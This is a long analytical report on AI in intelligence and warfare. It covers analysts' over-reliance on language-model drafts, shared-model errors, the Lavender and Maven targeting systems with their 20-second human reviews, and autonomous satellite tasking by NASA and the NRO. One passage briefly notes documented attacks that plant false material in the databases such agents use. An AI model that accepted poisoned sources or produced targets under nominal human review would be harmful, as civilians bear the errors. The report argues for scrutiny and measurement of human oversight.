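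The editor may have deleted little text either because the drafts were nearly correct or because she missed some of the mistakes. Suppose she removed 2% of the text. If 2% was wrong, she may have caught everything, but if 6% was wrong, she missed at least two-thirds of it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by inserting false statements into the drafts and counting how many she found, much as the aircraft experiments deliberately include wrong advice.

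SmartBook dates from 2023, and its language models are now old. Research on how well such systems work has advanced less than the models. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies in July 2026. More than twenty listed hallucination, in which a model presents invented material as fact, as a concern, but only one had measured how often it happened in a complete system for open-source intelligence. That system hallucinated 4% of the time, in favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

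The choice of test can also make a model look much better than it is. In one study in the review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. Another study had models do the actual work of cybersecurity analysts: sorting incoming material, investigating it and writing a report. No model met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or for report quality. Both studies used older models, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between answering questions and doing the job.

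Palmieri and colleagues also found that researchers had studied collection and analysis far more than verification, reporting and decision support. They advise letting language models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. That is sensible, but it relies on people for the work that researchers have studied least. The phrase "help with collection" also needs care, because some of the systems in the review choose their own search tools and decide what to look up next, which makes them autonomous collectors even when everything they find is public.

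None of the agents in the review was tested against an opponent, although researchers have documented attacks such as planting false material in the databases these systems use. A 4% error rate on honest sources would be a poor guide to how the system performs when a rival is trying to deceive it.

### When many analysts use one model

Agencies usually gain confidence when several analysts reach the same conclusion. This is reasonable if the analysts worked independently, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake, but if they used the same model, a single error in its output can reach all of them.

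Suppose the missile unit is as likely to leave its base as to stay. Five analysts study the question, and each is right 80% of the time, whichever the unit is going to do. All five conclude that it will leave. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they reached it:

| How the analysts worked | Chance that all five say "leave" if the unit is leaving | Chance that all five say "leave" if it is staying | Chance that the unit is leaving, given that all five say so |
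|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32.8% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Independently nine times in ten, but otherwise all adopting the model's answer | 37.5% | 2.0% | 95% |
| Always adopting the model's answer | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the first row, all five analysts must make separate mistakes, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. In the last row, only the model has to be wrong, and in this example it has the same 20% chance of error as each analyst. Five analysts who copy the model therefore provide no more evidence than the model alone.

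The middle row is the most worrying. The analysts think for themselves nine times out of ten and could truthfully say they rarely copy the software. Yet the chance that their unanimous conclusion is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Independent mistakes almost never coincide, so even occasional copying accounts for nearly all the cases in which everyone is wrong.

The cadets' low error rate is therefore less reassuring for an agency than for one person. An average of 8.3% could mean that each wrong recommendation misleads a few people, or that most mislead nobody and an unusually persuasive one misleads nearly everyone. The second pattern is far more dangerous to an agency that looks for agreement among its analysts.

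Managers may not notice the copying, because five analysts can rewrite the same machine draft in different words, or ask different questions and receive the same twenty passages. As with the lorry driver's story, managers may mistake one repeated source for several, but here the source is the software, which doesn't appear in the list of sources.

Using several suppliers, as the CIA now wants, may reduce the problem but won't remove it. If a report is missing from the files, every model that searches them will miss it, and models trained on the same archive may learn the same errors. An agency would do better to have at least some analysts reach a conclusion before they consult any model, and to tell managers which analysts did.

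### What a simulated crisis can show

Intelligence services may also want to know how well a language model itself judges an adversary's intentions. Real crises are a poor test because they are rare and governments often keep their intentions secret afterwards. In a simulation, the designers can decide in advance that a fictional state is bluffing, give the model the state's troop movements and public statements, and check whether the model identifies the bluff.

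Researchers can find systematic mistakes by running the same crisis scenario hundreds of times and changing a single detail, such as the name of the country. If the model predicts an attack when the troops belong to one state but an exercise when identical troops belong to another, it is relying on the country's reputation. Researchers can also test whether the prediction changes when they add that the soldiers have gone home on leave.

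A simulation is much less useful for estimating how often the model's warnings would be right in practice. Suppose a model detects 90% of planned attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. If half the simulated crises end in an attack, 90% of its warnings will be correct. If only one in fifty real crises ends in an attack, about 16% of its warnings will be correct. The model's detection and false alarm rates are the same in both cases, but attacks are so much rarer in the second that most alarms are false. The designers chose the proportion of attacks in the simulation, so they largely determined how reliable the warnings appear.

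The fictional government in a simulation also has a definite plan, because someone wrote one, whereas a real commander may not have decided yet. A model that does well in simulations may have learned to find hidden plans, and could report one where none exists.

### Whether training, explanations or stated uncertainty help

Agencies often propose to solve over-reliance by training staff, adding explanations to the software's output, or showing how uncertain that output is. The experiments give each measure some support, but none reliably solves the problem.

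The West Point results are the best evidence that training helps, but the training was not randomly assigned, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. In the earlier survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with very little, so a one-day course could move staff from wariness to overconfidence. An agency could test this by training a random half of a class and then giving everyone the same drafts containing errors.

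Explanations made the Israeli participants less averse to the machine's recommendations, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that they also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Lower aversion improves people's decisions if the system is usually right, but it does not necessarily reduce over-reliance, and the same explanations may help persuade people when the system is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The methods that worked best made people engage with the answer and verify it independently. A link to the intercepted call is therefore more useful to an analyst than a paragraph about why the model flagged the call as important.

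There is less evidence about how people respond when a machine displays its uncertainty. The closest test described the aircraft adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. This gave people a general idea of how far to trust it, but no probability for each answer. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they thought the adviser was well tested, compared with 4.6% when they thought it was still in testing. The description barely affected the young civilians.

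Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the researchers chose the label and the correctness of the advice separately, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets couldn't have known that. Their response shows that a label can change how much people rely on a system even when the label is unrelated to the system's accuracy. An agency that displays "90% confident" beside each answer must therefore check, on its own material, that such answers are right about 90% of the time.

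Better models may make over-reliance worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently very accurate than with those whose accuracy varied. An analyst who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to keep looking, but if she finds one in every five hundred, she will probably stop, and the remaining mistake will reach the minister. The agency may still be better off with the more accurate tool because it makes far fewer errors in total, but it should not count her review as a strong additional safeguard.

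A more promising approach is for the analyst to write down her main conclusion and its likelihood before opening the machine's draft, then explain any change she makes after reading it. This takes some of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency might require it only for key judgments. It also helps with accountability, because if the assessment turns out to be wrong, her manager can see whether she made the mistake before reading the draft or abandoned a correct answer afterward.

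## AI that recommends targets: Lavender and Maven

Armed forces also use AI for target nomination, which means proposing a person, place or object to attack. This is decision support because a person can refuse the proposal. The two best-known systems are Lavender, which Israeli officers say they used in Gaza, and the American Maven Smart System. Both militaries say that people make the final decision. That can be formally true even when the person deciding has a few seconds per target and no evidence except what the software supplies.

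### Lavender, as Israeli officers described it

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation, *‘Lavender’*, that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published on 3 April 2024. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets.

According to these officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A score of 80 means an 80% chance only if someone has checked the scores against real cases.

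The commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of incriminating characteristics include changing phones every few months, moving house often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Civilians in a war do all of these things too. Publishing the examples also showed militants how to avoid detection, for instance by keeping the same phone. Civilians who don't know the criteria might still raise their scores by replacing a broken phone.

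The army set a threshold score, above which a person became a potential target. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the threshold. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. Lowering the threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the potential targets. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. This made Lavender more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

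About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

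Listening for a male voice could not catch what B. considered the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Such a mistake also endangered others, because another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

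The location could also be wrong. If Lavender is right about a man 90% of the time, and the army is right about where he is 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of cases, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. +972 reported that on several occasions the army bombed a house when the target was not inside.

The Gospel, also called Habsora, is a separate Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures where the army believes militants operate. An earlier +972 report, cited in The Conversation, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". A reviewer can use a recent photograph to see whether a building is still standing or has a playground beside it, but not to confirm that a person belongs to an armed group. The photograph may not show who uses the building either, so the Gospel's proposals also depend on intelligence that the reviewer has to trust or check.

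### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints their full statement, in which they call the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They say it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and they deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify each target, and commanders must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

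Part of the disagreement may arise because the statement describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The denial that any such AI exists is harder to accept, because +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described one. He said the system finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and that the army used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

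The officers' accounts appear to conflict on timing. They place the approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF open their systems to outsiders, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

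The officers say that Lavender was an auxiliary tool until the army told officers to treat its output much like an order. If they are right, its software did not have to change for it to become nearly a decision-maker, so an outsider who inspected only the software could not tell which of the two roles it had.

### What the error rate means

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or a little over nine weeks for a hundred officers working 40 hours a week. That is a long time in a war, but the time spent on each person depends on how many reviewers a commander assigns and how long he is willing to wait.

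The figure of 3,700 is only a rough guide. It covers people Lavender marked, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The staff tested a sample at one threshold, but the total of 37,000 may include people Lavender marked at a lower one, where mistakes were probably more common. They also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. If a reviewer counted a ministry clerk as affiliated, the test would have recorded the clerk as a correct identification.

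The sample measured how many of the people Lavender flagged were in fact members. Developers often quote accuracy figures that instead measure how well software recognises members and, separately, non-members. The two kinds of figure differ greatly when members are rare.

Suppose a city has one million residents and 1,000 of them belong to an armed group. Software detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 members and 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about one flagged person in twelve is a member, even though the software classified 99% of the city correctly. The same base-rate problem caused the false alarms in the earlier example of crisis warnings.

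Lowering the threshold makes it worse. In this example, the lower threshold catches half of the members whom the software had missed, but doubles the false alarm rate:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 900 | 950 |
| Non-members flagged | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 8.3% | 4.5% |

The city gains 50 correct flags at the cost of 9,990 wrong ones, or about 200 for each additional member.

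A quick human check can look more useful than it is. Suppose every member is a man and half of the wrongly flagged people are women. At the higher threshold, a reviewer who checks only each person's sex will reject 4,995 people, nearly half of the list. About 85% of the people he approves will still be non-members, but his supervisor may take the high number of rejections as proof that he is exercising judgement.

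The reported result for Lavender was much better than this, with 90% of the people in the sample correctly marked. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender wrongly marked fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's non-members. That would be impressive for a classifier, but 3,700 people would still be on the list by mistake.

### Maven, from white dots to ranked targets

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, had conceived the project. According to Lawfare, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on screen whenever the model recognised a particular object, but an analyst still had to decide whether the object mattered.

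The early software was unreliable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The trials followed Maven's first deployments in December 2017, so the figure is weak evidence of how the current system performs. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft found finer categories so difficult that it limited one early model to "people" and "vehicles". Experienced drone screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, though the distinction may depend on three pixels.

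Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrongful attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people wrongly judged it hostile. Without the detection, though, the commander would not have had to make that decision during the raid.

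The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, goes further than detecting objects. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* traces its development to exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Accounts by Manson, by Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) and by the Washington Post suggest that an operator now works through these steps:

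1. The system combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports on one map. White dots mark objects, with their coordinates, their elevation, what they are and whether they are friendly or hostile.
2. The software proposes some of these as targets and ranks them by importance.
3. The operator turns a proposed target into a targeting workflow. The software weighs the available forces and gives the commander options for attacking it, including a suitable weapon.
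4. The commander decides whether to attack.
5. After a strike, the system analyses the results.

Labelling and ranking require different kinds of judgement. An analyst can check the label "truck" against the image, but ranking the truck above a radar station depends on the commander's aims and what the enemy is likely to do next.

Maven also changes who sees intelligence first. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that much of Cukor's struggle was to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to operations. This avoids delays, but it can also remove the analyst who would have written that a building is probably a barracks, with low confidence because the last image is old. A dot on a map can show the same warning only if designers add it and operators read it.

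*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Army Times describes a goal of examining 1,000 targets an hour with small teams. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Using fewer people may be efficient, but it also leaves fewer people to notice when something is wrong.

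### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

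News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, says that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model during preparations for the war. Together they proposed hundreds of targets, gave exact coordinates and ranked them. Some of the first day's targets may therefore have been reviewed well before the attack, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets does not give the review time per target. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or for how long.

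In March 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from at least 52 hours to 2.4 minutes. Even working twelve hours every day, that person would have had only about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have reviewed the work before any strike. But if his claim is even roughly right, the planner could not have read much of the underlying intelligence.

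On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. Media reports cite American officials confirming US involvement, and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's part in the mistake remains unproven.

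If outdated intelligence was the main cause, more time with the same file might not have saved the school. The reviewer would have needed to see how old the information was and to have the authority to delay the strike until a new image arrived. In that case, collecting new intelligence is part of the safeguard, because an analyst can spend hours comparing old information without learning that a building has changed use.

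Speed also creates pressure to find more targets. In July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. B. said the army in Gaza also ran out of targets quickly, and then lowered its threshold. No public evidence shows that American forces lowered theirs, but any force that measures progress by the number of strikes has a reason to accept weaker target nominations once it has used up the good ones.

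### What the reviewer sees and what remains afterwards

The public evidence on the two systems is uneven. For Lavender, the officers and the IDF describe two different kinds of review:

| | Lavender, according to the officers | Lavender, according to the IDF | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the reviewer sees** | A person whose score passed the threshold, and a voice that shows whether he is a man | Intelligence from several sources, for the analyst to examine independently | A map with labelled objects, then ranked targets and options for attacking them |
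| **Time for each target** | About 20 seconds for suspected junior militants | Not stated | Not published |
| **What the military records** | Not known | An individual assessment of each target, in an unknown form | Not published |

Whether anyone can investigate a mistake depends on the last row of the table. One night in February 2024, American forces carried out 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and one of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a military official said Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets in the operation. The military acknowledged that the strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. It later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike.

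Without that information, the military can't calculate how often Maven's nominations lead to civilian deaths or compare that rate with the rate for nominations people make unaided. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States introduced Maven there, and no evidence that the software reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

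A log like the one for drafted assessments would help here too if it also recorded the age of each source, how long the reviewer took and who set the threshold. Lowering a threshold can add thousands of people to a list at once, and a reviewer looking at one person's file may not know this has happened. If investigators question only the officer who approved the strike, they will miss the person who set the threshold that put the target on the list.

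### Whether a person's approval is enough

Cooper made the case for human approval in March 2026, saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The commander has legal authority, can refuse, and remains responsible whatever the software proposes. Supporters add that the software should be compared with tired and frightened people working without it. B. made this argument about Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

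Another Israeli officer defended short reviews as a sensible use of scarce time. He thought it worth investigating a senior commander carefully, but not every junior militant. Intelligence analysts routinely sort work by importance, but a target's rank is a poor guide to how careful the review should be, because a family living upstairs is in as much danger whether the target is a junior militant or a senior commander. Deciding by rank also assumes that the person is a militant, which the review is supposed to establish.

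The comparison with unaided people is a better argument, but neither military has published the evidence needed to support it. A system could make fewer mistakes per strike and still kill more civilians if it allows many more strikes. For example, if the error rate halved but the number of strikes rose fivefold, there would be two and a half times as many mistakes.

Critics reply that approval can become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. He also warned that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when the machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Wood and colleagues add two dangers of decision support: framing effects, where the presentation of a choice changes the decision, and action bias, a tendency to prefer acting over waiting. A reviewer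 who sees a ranked target already paired with a weapon faces both. The experiments on machine advice don't settle how a reviewer will respond, since some soldiers followed wrong advice and others were too reluctant to use good advice.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention. Lavender would fall outside that definition because an officer still intervened, with a 20-second check. The definition does not address whether the person who intervenes has any chance of noticing a mistake.

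Review time helps show whether a human controls the decision. Suppose a proper check takes at least ten minutes because the reviewer must open two independent sources, confirm the date of the latest image and find out who currently holds the phone. If the average review lasts 20 seconds, the reviewer cannot be doing that check, which is good evidence that control is missing. A ten-minute average would be only weak evidence of control, since the reviewer might spend the time reading the software's own summary.

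The refusal rate gives a second test. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse only ten, they approve at least 90 wrong ones. A military can make this calculation only if it knows the error rate, which it has to measure by investigating a sample of approved targets, ideally before attacking them.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine gave it. Maven already analyses the results of strikes, but that may not be an independent check. If its data wrongly list a school as a barracks, the system could report that the strike destroyed a barracks. Investigators need information from outside the system, such as fresh images, hospital records or accounts from nearby residents.

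## Satellites that choose where to look

A satellite that picks its own next photograph meets the definition of autonomous collection, because nobody can refuse its choice the way an officer can refuse a target that Maven proposes. It is the mildest form, because the owner already controls the sensor and the satellite would have passed over the area anyway. It does not enter anyone's building or network, and people on the ground will rarely notice that a camera has turned. If it chooses badly, the main loss is the photograph it could have taken somewhere else.

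The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs America's spy satellites. It has launched more than 200 in the past few years, but Bill Adkins, its second-in-command, described its capability in August as "not infinite" (NRO, 2026).

### Tipping and cueing

In tipping and cueing, one sensor's detection (the tip) leads to an instruction for another sensor to look (the cue). The method usually pairs a sensor that covers a wide area in little detail with one that covers a small area in more detail. BlackSky, an American satellite company, is developing wide-area satellites with funding from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). They will cue the company's existing satellites, which can return to the same place quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO funds BlackSky for new satellites, AI-optimized image detection system*.

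For the missile unit in the earlier examples, the loop might run like this:

| Step | What the software does | Who typically did it before |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | It finds large vehicles near the base in a wide radar image. | An image analyst |
| **Rank** | It compares the base with the government's standing priorities and places it above a shipyard. | A collection manager, who weighed requests from competing offices |
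| **Check what can be seen** | It works out which satellites will pass, when, at what angle and through how much cloud. | A planner with orbit and weather data |
| **Reschedule** | It gives the base the two o'clock slot and drops the shipyard. | The planner, and operators who sent the commands |
| **Observe** | The satellite takes the photograph, and the software searches it for vehicles, which may start the loop again. | An analyst, who decided whether to ask for another image |

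The loop counts as autonomous collection only if the software carries out the fourth step without an officer's approval. The second step needs the most judgement because it determines what the government will not see that afternoon.

### NASA's Dynamic Targeting test

The best public account of a satellite choosing on its own where to look comes from science. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested a technique called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite. Its first task was to avoid photographing clouds, which can block an optical camera's view up to two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025).

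Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe the sequence they designed:

1. The satellite has only one camera, so it tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground ahead.
2. A neural network on board marks the clouds in that image.
3. The software adds up the cloud along each part of the satellite's path and picks the strip with the least.
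4. It converts the strip into an angle for the camera, using values that engineers calculated on the ground beforehand.
5. The satellite, which may already have started tilting back, photographs the chosen strip as it passes over.

If the scene is too cloudy, the satellite can cancel the photograph and save the storage for another target.

The satellite looks about 500 km ahead and travels at 7.5 km a second, so it has about 67 seconds to do all this. Turning the satellite and reading the image out of the camera take up much of that time, and Chien and colleagues allow six seconds for the analysis. To approve the choice, an officer would have to receive the image, study it and reply in roughly those six seconds, and could do so only if the satellite were in contact with the ground. That rules out ordinary approval, but engineers still decide in advance what the satellite may look for and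 how far it may turn.

This argument from speed applies to a single satellite on a single pass. JPL also wants a leading satellite to alert others behind it. According to a JPL presentation, its researchers planned a year-long demonstration in 2026 and 2027 of satellites that task themselves and each other. If the second satellite is twenty minutes behind the first, a duty officer has time to review the alert and reject it, so an agency that removes the officer needs a reason other than speed.

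The test also provides little evidence of how well software would choose intelligence targets. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite, which measures greenhouse gases, already routinely avoids clouds in the way tested. People can easily check whether software recognised a cloud, and nobody is trying to disguise the clouds. But a launcher's crew may be trying to hide it, and even a perfect photograph may not show whether the crew is leaving for war or for an exercise.

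### What the NRO has released about Sentient

The NRO has worked on a much more ambitious system, a research and development programme called Sentient. In 2019 the agency released several partly redacted documents about it. Dates in the documents suggest that the NRO wrote at least some of them around 2015 and 2016.

*Sentient Program* (2019), an NRO fact sheet, describes Sentient as an "automated tipping and cueing system". The system sends analysts alerts, directs collection according to what is feasible, and has a visual interface that helps analysts understand its automated decisions. Talking points from the NRO (2016) list four functions: taking in data, making sense of it, coordinating collection and working with people. As part of making sense of the data, Sentient was meant to identify what further information was needed and then try to collect it.

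Analysts contribute mainly by preparing "mission threads". They break a problem into the signs that would reveal an activity, the sensors that might detect those signs and a targeting strategy. For the missile unit, the signs might be fuel trucks, open shed doors and a burst of radio traffic. The analyst's judgement then affects many photographs she never individually requests. The NRO promised to involve analysts "throughout the cycle" while tasking and collection happened "at machine speed". That speed is hard to reconcile with a person approving each image, which suggests that people were on the loop, but the documents don't settle the matter.

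They are also unclear about how far the programme got. NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) separates a long-term vision from the work the agency was funding, a research environment for demonstrating the technology. One of its aims was to "demonstrate automatic tasking and collection capability". But in a communications plan, the NRO (2019) refers to current users and to "Sentient-driven collection", so Sentient had probably directed some real satellites by then. It remains secret how many satellites it directed, how often and with whose approval.

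Journalists have gone further. Sarah Scoles wrote in The Verge in 2019 that Sentient "is (or at least aims to be)" a tool that anticipates the future and points satellites at the most interesting parts of it. Her hedge is appropriate because the NRO said Sentient would model what adversaries might do next but did not show that it could. The Black Vault, a website about declassified government records, quotes her but describes the programme as "in full operation", which the released documents don't establish. The programme's name is also misleading. In the white paper, "self-aware" means that the software tracks which satellites are available and how well they are working.

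### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

NRO operators used to control each satellite individually from the ground. In September 2025 Chris Scolese, then the agency's director, said he wanted a user to be able to ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait, after which "the system could go off and do it". He also mentioned satellites called Big Impact that were testing autonomous operations, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025). These statements don't mention Sentient.

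In April, Adkins (2026) said in *Vigilance Without Delay* that AI already allowed "adaptive tasking, autonomous operation" on NRO satellites. Three weeks later, Scolese (2026) described AI agents that the NRO was still introducing in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*. "Collection agents" will monitor gaps in information and "drive dynamic collection" on the Pentagon's emerging priorities. Neither speaker specified whether an officer will approve each change to the schedule.

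People are still involved. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questions for the Record for Dr. Roger Mason* (2026), addressed to the man who replaced Scolese in August, describe staff at a ground station in Colorado as responsible for commanding reconnaissance satellites. But the person who asks about ships in the Taiwan Strait approves only the question. She doesn't choose which photographs the satellites take, and may never learn which other requests those photographs displaced.

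Scolese's main argument for autonomy is that the constellation will outgrow what human operators can manage. Adkins said that the NRO's new network of smaller satellites made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, about one every 79 seconds. One officer on duty could not review them properly. Ten officers working at once would have about 13 minutes for each collection. Covering those ten posts around the clock would take at least 42 people on 40-hour weeks, which is expensive but possible. Scolese's argument is therefore stronger for automating the schedule than for removing a person's power to refuse a collection, since moving one satellite can affect the plans for many others.

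### When no reports means that nobody looked

In its communications plan, the NRO wanted to persuade analysts that "activity-based" collection has significant advantages over "schedule-driven" collection. A schedule-driven system photographs a fixed list of places at set intervals, and many of the images show nothing new. An activity-based system photographs places where it has detected or predicts activity, so it should find more per photograph. It also collects more and more information about places it has already flagged as interesting.

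The white paper gives grounds for this concern because it says Sentient was meant to apply "priorities, historical knowledge, signatures, and patterns". If past detections determine where the satellites look next, they also limit where new detections can occur. The released text doesn't describe a safeguard against this, though the NRO may have blacked one out.

In an invented example, two bases, East and West, house identical missile units, and on average one photograph in ten of either base shows launchers in the open. In the first month, the software takes 50 photographs of each base. By chance, launchers appear in six photographs of East and four of West. The software then rates East as more active and gives it 90 of the next month's 100 photographs.

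The expected count is now nine sightings at East and one at West. An analyst who counts only sightings will think East is nine times as active, and the software will treat the result as confirming its choice. With a full log, she can divide each base's sightings by the number of photographs taken there and see that the rate at both is still one in ten.

No calculation can replace the missing photographs of West, though. Suppose all ten show closed sheds, and she wants to know whether the unit is still there. Before seeing them, she thought there was an even chance that it was. If the unit is there, ten photographs will all miss the launchers 35% of the time (0.9^10), so the chance that it is there has fallen only to 26%. On the American scale that is "unlikely", well above "almost no chance". Ninety such photographs would have reduced it to less than 0.01%.

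The service can limit the problem by keeping some photographs out of the software's control. In this version it reserves 20 of the 100 and assigns them at random, so that each base gets about ten of them. The software divides the other 80 as before:

| | Software assigns all 100 | Service reserves 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of East | 90 | 82 |
| Photographs of West | 10 | 18 |
| Expected sightings at East | 9 | 8.2 |
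| Chance that West's unit is still there if every photograph of West is empty | 26% | 13% |

The reserve halves the remaining doubt about West and reduces sightings at East by less than one a month. These figures assume that each photograph is an independent chance to see the launchers. Ten photographs taken on the same afternoon would be much less useful than ten spread over the month.

Analysts should choose some of the reserved photographs, and others should be chosen at random. An analyst can follow a theory that isn't in the software, such as that the unit will load at a railway yard. But she may also share the software's assumptions, and a random choice doesn't depend on them. With thousands of possible sites, the service would have to draw at random from a list of plausible ones to avoid photographing a lot of empty desert. Commanders will want to take the reserve for themselves in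 a crisis, when an attack from an unexpected place would do the most damage.

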